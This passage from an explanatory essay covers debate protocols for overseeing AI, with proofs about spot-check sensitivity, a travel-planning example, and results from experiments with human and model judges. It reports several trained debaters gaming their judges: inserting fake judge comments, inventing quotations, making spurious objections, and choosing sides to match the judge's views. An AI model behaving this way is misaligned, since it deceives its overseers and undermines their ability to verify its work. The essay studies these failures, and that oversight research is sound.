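If ρ is 4 and the tree has three steps with 99 sub-claims at each step, that chance is 1 in 64. A full check would cover 970,299 leaf facts.

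With a 1 in 64 chance of being caught, a liar usually wins a single debate. But an honest Alice never loses if the judge is reliable, so one loss is enough to expose a liar. After 191 repetitions, the chance of catching a liar is about 95%. Raising the limit on ρ from 4 to 10 would admit more arguments, but with three steps the chance of catching a liar in each debate could fall to 1 in 1,000.

Li and colleagues prove that cleverer rules can't do much better, at least while the rules treat human judgement as something that debaters can only consult, one question at a time. If ρ is at least 4 at each of three steps, a checker who wants to be right 95% of the time needs at least (1 − 2 × 0.05) × 64 looks, or 58, counting everything that an honest Bob and the judge look up between them.

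For example, suppose an answer requires 99 facts, all of them true, and a checker looks at ten. However the checker chooses, at least one of the 99 has no more than a 10 in 99 chance of being among the ten. If that fact alone were false, the answer would reverse, but the checker would see the same things about 90% of the time. So the checker can't reliably tell the two cases apart. With each further step of a tree, there are at least ρ times as many places where an error could go unnoticed.

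The proof holds even if the checker can see the whole tree, question Alice freely and choose each look based on what the last one showed. It assumes that the leaf facts are all different, since 99 copies of one question would need only one look. Li and colleagues note that the same scaling also follows from *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan, 2013), which studies how such measures grow when one function is nested inside another.

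### The trip's prices

The invented prices for Alaska and Bali show how much ρ can differ between two claims that rest on nearly the same facts. Bali is $825 under budget, and Alaska costs $125 less than Bali.

We assume no price is off by more than $300. The protocol needs yes-or-no sub-claims, so each price becomes a claim that the true price is no worse for Alice's conclusion than the one she gives.

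| Claim | Room for error | Prices involved | Wrong prices needed to reverse it | ρ | Chance that one random check finds a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bali fits the budget | $825 | 4 | 3 | 4/3 | 3/4 |
| Alaska is cheaper | $125 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 1/7 |

Two wrong prices could add at most $600 to Bali's total, which would still leave it within the budget. So if the claim is false, at least three of the four prices must be wrong, and a traveller who checks any two of them is certain to find a wrong one.

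If the claim that Alaska is cheaper is false, the whole error could be in any one of the seven prices, so the traveller would have to check them all to be certain. More precise prices would help. If none were off by more than $100, at least two would have to be wrong for the claim to be false, so ρ would fall to 3.5 and a random check would have a 2/7 chance of finding a lie. If none were off by more than $15, even seven errors couldn't add up to the $125.

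The prices needn't all have the same limit on error. Suppose the flight to Bali could be off by $1,400, as Alice's figure was in the earlier dispute, but the other three prices could be off by only $250 each. Those three could add at most $750, so Bali can't exceed its budget unless the flight price is wrong. Bob should then check the flight every time, and ρ is 1.

The choice between the trips is less sensitive to errors than the comparison of their costs. Seven errors of $300, all in Alaska's favour, would take only 24 points off Bali's 28.5-point lead in the weighted score. Any set of errors that reverses the choice must therefore include an error about rain, which is worth 36 points. So ρ is again 1, and the traveller should check the weather records rather than the hotel prices.

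### Spot checks without an opponent

If a conclusion can hold even when some answers are wrong, a judge may not need two debaters. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out that debate's assumption of two equally capable models, one of them truthful, may not be realistic. They study what a judge can check with one model and a few questions to people or a database.

They require the result to stay the same when any small fraction of the answers is wrong. If that fraction is 10%, the judge needs to spot-check on the order of ten answers, however many there are in total. In the example with 99 papers, a judge who picks one paper from all 99 has a 17% chance of finding one of the 17 lies. Li and colleagues' Bob has a 26% chance because he ignores the papers that Alice admits don't support her.

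The main difficulty is that each question may depend on earlier answers. A dishonest model could wait to see which answers the judge wants to check, then invent earlier questions and answers to fit them. Chen and colleagues therefore make the model send short mathematical summaries of all its questions and answers before the spot check, so that it can't change them afterwards. Their method needs a complete description of the procedure at the start, while a debater can split a claim during the debate.

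A method without an opponent still needs stability. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier proof that no such method works for every procedure, because the judge may have to check every answer when the result depends on all of them being right.

### Correct arguments that fail the test

A drawback of these protocols is that an honest Alice can lose. With a limit of 4, she can defend a true majority only if at least 66 of the 99 papers support it. If 33 or fewer do, she can defend the answer "no". If 34 to 65 do, one of the two answers is still right, but no honest argument from the papers passes, so she would have to find another way to split the question.

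Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction, because people should distrust an argument that depends on dozens of uncertain judgements all being right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare it to scientific reviews that drop one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes. Sensitivity to a single error is a good reason to reject a 50–49 majority of papers of doubtful quality, but a much weaker reason to reject an argument whose steps are all solid. A mathematical proof with 60 necessary steps has a ρ of 60, and the honest physics arguments from OpenAI's debates would probably fail the restriction for the same reason.

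Grouping the conditions doesn't help either. A list of 64 required facts has a ρ of 64. Alice could instead make four groups of four groups of four, which gives a ρ of 4 at each step. But there are then three steps, so the chance of finding one false fact is still 1 in 64.

Extra sources for each condition make the argument safer only if there is some reason to think they won't all be wrong together, as 13 reviews from one tour group might be. The protocol doesn't check that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest taking a vote among several independent sources, which works against errors that occur separately. But a vote can also make a lie harder to find. Suppose a trip has ten conditions and Alice says that 13 sources support each one. If one condition is false, she may have misreported only seven of the 130 sources, so checking one source at random finds a lie about 5% of the time. Checking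 one of the ten conditions directly would find it 10% of the time.

A short checklist is still fine. The trip to Bali requires a passport, a visa and free dates, so ρ is 3, within a limit of 4. A list of ten conditions would exceed the limit, but the traveller can check all ten and be certain of finding any error. Picking conditions at random would take 29 checks to reach a 95% chance of finding an error. Required conditions become a problem when there are too many to check, or when each needs a long argument of its own.

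### What the guarantees assume

Li and colleagues' protocol handles only yes-or-no sub-claims, such as "The passport will arrive by 25 January" but not "The hotel is pleasant". A sub-claim about a price or a temperature needs a cut-off or a limit on its error, like the $300 above, and ρ is only as reliable as that limit. If the traveller gets the limit wrong, an error in one price could overturn a conclusion that seemed to require errors in three.

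Everyone also has to agree on the combining rule, and the judge must be able to tell whether a split supports the claim. The calculation of ρ accounts for wrong answers within a split, but not for a badly chosen split. Alice's misleading case for Alaska, built on flying time, paperwork and time zones, would have a ρ of 1.5 under a majority vote and pass the test easily.

Finally, the proofs assume a reliable judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that formal analyses of debate treat people's judgements as the definition of what is correct, while a real person may make mistakes when checking. This matters more when one lost debate is enough to convict Alice. If the judge wrongly rejects a true leaf fact 1% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, an honest Alice has only a 15% chance of winning all 191 debates. A majority vote of three people on each fact would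 raise that to about 94%, but only if they don't share a misconception.

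## What experiments with people and models found

A debate over sub-claims works only if the judge rules correctly on leaf facts, the debaters find the sub-claim that matters, and someone chooses a combining rule that fits the question. Most experiments test the judge. A few involve sub-claims, but none of those described here compares an additive rule with a conditional one.

### Debating single pixels

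The purest test of debate over low-level facts is Irving and colleagues' 2018 game with handwritten digits. Each fact was the brightness of one pixel, which the debaters couldn't misreport. The judge was a small neural network that the researchers had trained to recognise digits from a few bright pixels picked at random, and then left unchanged.

The debaters were search programs rather than trained models. Before each move, a program simulated 10,000 ways the game could continue and checked how the judge would respond, so both sides played close to perfectly. For each image, the liar played a separate game with each of the nine false digits and won if any of the lies succeeded.

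| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, honest side first | Honest wins, liar first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 83.8% | 86.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 87.4% | 90.4% | 88.9% |

Six pixels chosen in a debate were far more useful to the judge than six random ones. Going second helped the honest side by about three points. When the liar didn't have to commit to a digit, the honest side's average win rate in the six-pixel game fell to 74.4%. The order also mattered much more, as the honest side won 67.4% of games when it went first and 81.5% when it went second. This fits Kovařík and Carey's suggestion that a large gap between the two orders is a warning sign.

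Most of the successful lies involved an 8 or a 9. It was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is because debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest debater couldn't rule out an 8 by showing a dark pixel where an 8 would have a line. A vacation debate would have the same flaw if debaters could cite what a hotel offers but not what it lacks.

The game tests debate but not splitting a question into facts. No debater makes a claim about a group of pixels, and the network combines the pixels in whatever way it learned from random examples. The game also can't show whether a judge would catch a false leaf fact, because it contains no false ones.

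### Debates over hidden texts

Later experiments replaced the image with a long story that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't, so quotations from the story served as leaf facts. According to Kenton and colleagues, the first such debates between people, in 2022, lasted one or two turns and didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues ran longer debates between people, and their judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when a single consultant argued for one answer. Debates between copies of GPT-4 didn't bring the same benefit.

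In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), debates between models also helped model judges, who were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Their accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive, but fell as consultants became more persuasive. With debate, the judges reached 75.6% accuracy, well below the 92.5% of a judge with access to the story.

It isn't clear how much of this benefit came from the debaters answering each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges were 77% accurate with debate and 68% accurate with a single consultant. But judges did almost as well as in debate when they heard two consultants argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments. Either the debaters weren't refuting each other in a useful way, or the judge gained nothing from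 the refutations.

Hiding the text also gives debate an easy way to help, since any relevant quotation gives the judge new information. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, paired weak judges with stronger debaters and included tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge. On those tasks, judges didn't consistently do better with debate than when they answered alone. For example, a debater who quotes the passport office's website clearly helps a traveller who can't open it, but it is less clear that the debater helps one who has the page open and doesn't understand it.

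*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes debates that deliberately didn't split the question into a tree of smaller ones. Each debate ran as one continuous transcript, and the judge assessed the whole argument rather than a single decisive point. The team expected this to make the process less brittle, but also to make some questions extremely resource-intensive to settle and others perhaps impossible.

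### Splitting without an opponent

In 2020, Ought tested whether people could judge the steps of an argument separately. Its researchers wrote short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews, and showed each participant a single step without the review or the other steps. This exposed some of the false claims, because their arguments contained a step that people found implausible. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, which made the method unreliable even for arguments of one to five steps. This result is more worrying for claims such as "the hotel is pleasant" than for claims about fares or dates, which leave less room for disagreement than a film critic's opinion.

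In 2023, researchers at Anthropic had a language model split questions into sub-questions and answer each in a separate context, where it couldn't see the rest of the problem. The model's written reasoning reflected how it reached its answers more faithfully than ordinary step-by-step reasoning did, but the answers were somewhat less accurate. Because the model did the splitting, answering and combining itself, it isn't possible to tell from the overall accuracy which step caused the errors.

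### Whether judges check what they hear

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a study from May 2026, tested debate without hiding any information from the judge. A strong model proposed a solution to a problem. The same model, acting as critic, then agreed or disagreed with the solution and argued for its view, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require working out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. As a baseline, the judge heard only the proposer defending its own solution.

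Each score is the average of the judge's F1 on right solutions and its F1 on wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The last two columns show the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it did some checking of its own.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change with debate | Checked, proposer only | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
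| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

The first result depends partly on the wording of the judge's instructions. With simpler wording, the baseline improved and the gain from debate fell to 7.3 points.

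In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic and the unaided judge were about equally good at this. The judges in those two pairings also checked less when a critic was present, and tended to summarise its disagreement as if it were testimony. Since a weak critic and a passive judge always appeared together, these five pairings can't show which matters more.

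Debate helped mainly because judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. A good critic gave the judge something specific to test, such as an input that makes the program fail or a grid that doesn't fit the proposed rule. These are excellent leaf facts, but they are useful only if the judge tests them. The two failing judges mostly recorded them without testing them.

In the successful pairings, rebuttals rarely affected the verdict, which was the same 94% to 99% of the time whether or not judges saw anything after the critic's opening statement. Recursion depends on later rounds, but this result is only weak evidence against it because these rebuttals didn't narrow the dispute to one sub-claim. The study also leaves open whether debate can turn a vague judgement into smaller claims that a judge can assess more reliably.

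*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a follow-up from June that adds mathematics, found that machine-generated labels for right and wrong answers were often mistaken. The researchers corrected one dataset and abandoned several others. When a label is wrong, a judge's correct ruling looks like an error, which could hide a real benefit from debate.

### Training with a critic

Those experiments used models without further training. The Google DeepMind experiment on mathematics problems also used debate to supply the rewards for training. A model that Kenton and colleagues trained on the correct answers reached a peak accuracy of 77.3%. Adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers.

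The transcripts show how the judge went wrong when there was no critic. Alice learned to insert fake comments from the judge or Bob. She did this in about 90% of her answers by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With Bob as critic, Alice didn't develop these tricks. Bob learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, which is close to what a debater should do with a weak sub-claim. He also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. At first he often conceded that Alice was right, but late in training he rarely did, even when his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions.

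Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob started to bluff, routinely inventing quotations and falsely accusing Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. It could have checked the quotations against the text it had been given, and few leaf facts are easier to check. When Alice could reply, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the normal judge was with a single criticism, although her replies were full of capital letters and accusations.

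The same researchers tried one kind of splitting, in which Alice set out her solution in numbered steps of limited length. Her accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell quickly, perhaps because the format took effort away from the mathematics. There was no critic to dispute individual steps, and the judge still ruled on the final answer, so this is only weak evidence about debating a solution step by step.

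Finding an error also turned out to be a different skill from persuading the judge of it. When Kenton and colleagues trained Bob with the correct answers, he learned to recognise wrong solutions accurately. When they instead rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, he improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too hard to sway or its rulings too noisy. A debater who goes straight to the false sub-claim could also struggle to persuade the judge.

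Two related experiments from 2026 had less encouraging results for training the critic. In one, by Wells and colleagues as described by Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. In the other, by Gould and colleagues, adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic to win brought little further improvement.

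### Looking for the point that decides the answer

In a debate over sub-claims, both sides should focus on the crux, the disputed point that the answer depends on. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made finding the crux the whole task. They used 620 difficult exam questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. The models worked together, with no incentive to win. In each of up to five turns, both models named the premise, inference or sub-question behind their disagreement, updated their confidence, and either kept their answer or adopted the other's.

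The researchers compared this with a debate in which neither model could change its answer. They used two pairs of consultants, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, and two much weaker judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. Averaged over all the conditions, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Weaker consultant alone | 35.4% |
| Debate with fixed answers | 49.2% |
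| Both consultants, without interaction | 57.0% |
| Looking for the crux | 62.1% |
| Stronger consultant alone | 64.6% |

One of the two answers was always right, so tossing a coin would be right half the time, and debate did no better than that. Reading two separate opinions helped these judges more than reading a debate. Looking for the crux beat debate in 10 of the 12 conditions. On average, though, it was slightly less accurate than always taking the stronger consultant's answer, which would require knowing which consultant was stronger.

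The average also combines very different results from different pairs of models. Looking for the crux beat debate by 21.3 points with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, but by only 4.3 with GPT-4o and Claude. On the hardest set of questions, the GPT-4o and Claude pair got only about 38% right this way, compared with 57% when the judge read their separate opinions. With stronger judges, debate had small advantages of 2.8 and 3.7 points.

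This experiment provides little evidence about whether a judge can rule on a crux, because the judge almost never had to. The consultants nearly always came to agree, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. It had to settle only 12 disagreements. A judge that relies on agreement this way has no protection when both consultants agree on a wrong answer.

Jiang and colleagues measured accuracy, agreement and confidence, which also don't show whether the models named the right crux. GPT-4o switched answers in 86% of its moves, and in 36% it abandoned the correct answer for the wrong one, which looks more like giving in than finding the decisive point. The consultants were also less well calibrated when they switched to a wrong answer or kept one. The method assumes that both models are honest, but debate is meant to work when one isn't.

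### Judges who start with false beliefs

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, studies judges who may distrust a debater who contradicts what they already believe, such as a traveller who is wrongly sure that Bali is dry in January. Its five experiments with people had 507 participants. The researchers chose ten little-known scientific and technological developments and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, one true and one false. About half the participants began with the correct general belief about their topic and half with a false one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the two statements, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

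The table shows the share of judges who chose the true statement before and after. The model judges here had no false beliefs planted in their instructions.

| Judge and method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, majority vote after debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| People, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
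| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate clearly moved people towards the truth, but individual judges still scored less than eight points above guessing. The debate group also started with more wrong answers than the group that heard a consultant, so it had more room to improve.

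Voting helped more, which is encouraging for rulings on leaf facts. Discussion after the debate didn't help, as groups went from 63.0% correct to 62.2%. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy, though. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of all judgements after the debate were correct, compared with 75% of the slightly more than a quarter made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100.

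Results varied widely among model judges. The gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant, while the changes for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude could be due to chance. In other tests, the researchers put a false belief in the judge's instructions. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. A model told to believe something false may just be following instructions, so it might treat a misconception of its own differently.

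None of these debates split a question into sub-claims, but one experiment tested whether a correction on one point carries over to another. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed might read a debate about American policy on them in the 1970s, then answer a question about a crash in 2000. After the debates, 58.4% of answers to the second question were right, up from 50.6% before, an increase the researchers couldn't distinguish from chance. Participants had no combining rule, so they had to work out for themselves how one fact affected the rest.

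The debates had true and false answers, but part of the vacation question depends on taste. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* tested models on subjective questions and let them choose a side. The models tended to choose the side that matched the judge's apparent views rather than the one they had favoured beforehand. If a traveller mentions loving beaches, both debaters may therefore recommend Bali. When the debaters spoke in turn, the second had a significant advantage. Models were more persuasive when they argued for the side they had originally favoured, although their arguments for the other side received higher ratings for quality.

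### Debating sub-claims with models

Guan and Hou (June 2026) ran the most direct test of debate over sub-claims with language models. They implemented prover-estimator debate, with Alice as the prover and Bob as the estimator, using multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words. The top claim was that a particular answer was correct. A stronger model checked the fact at the bottom of the tree of claims several times and took a majority vote.

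Both debaters began as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Bob trained after every batch of debates to bring his probabilities closer to the stronger model's rulings. Alice trained after every fifth batch and was rewarded for finding claims Bob had misjudged and for reaching correct final answers.

Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. Bob's accuracy on sub-claims stayed around 60%, with no clear upward trend. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and she behaved much like the original model. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better. The largest version took four days to complete 120 rounds of training, so Guan and Hou couldn't easily train it for longer.

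A sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model shows more basic problems. Alice's first sub-claim didn't represent the claim it was supposed to support, and the leaf fact had no direct connection to that sub-claim. This is like splitting "Bali is affordable" into a claim about Balinese history and then checking the date of a temple, which the judge can get right without learning anything about the price. Bob gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though he could see the passage.

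Guan and Hou conclude that scale alone doesn't explain the failure, because the rewards that should favour honesty in theory don't produce it in training. They may be right, but models that can't write a relevant sub-claim are weak evidence for that conclusion. They also kept the trees shallow and included no arguments with deliberately hidden errors, so they didn't test the protocol's intended protection against obfuscated arguments. They planned to compare the protocol with a single model and with ordinary recursive debate, but they report how training went rather than final accuracy against those alternatives. They propose starting with reliable checks of leaf facts and coherent splits, and only then training the two sides together.

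People have been better than small models at splitting a question into sub-claims. The physics debaters at OpenAI could produce relevant sub-claims, though they often couldn't find the false one. There is even less evidence on the newer protocol, which tests how sensitive a split is before the debate starts. For experiments with real models, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* cites three studies from 2023 and 2024, which predate the use of ρ in debate.

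### The untested combining rule

None of these experiments compared additive with conditional rules or gave the judge an explicit rule to apply. The digit classifier combined pixels in a way nobody specified. Judges of stories, programs and scientific claims formed an overall impression, and Jiang and colleagues' judge mostly accepted what the consultants had agreed on.

The nearest evidence comes from studies without debaters. MacGregor and Armstrong's participants estimated the parts of a quantity but didn't choose or apply the formulas for combining them. Fact-checking studies vary how finely they split a claim, which is a different question from how to combine the answers. The case for treating a sum of travel costs differently from an exception for rain therefore rests on arithmetic and proofs. No experiment has yet shown whether judges or debaters handle one better than the other.
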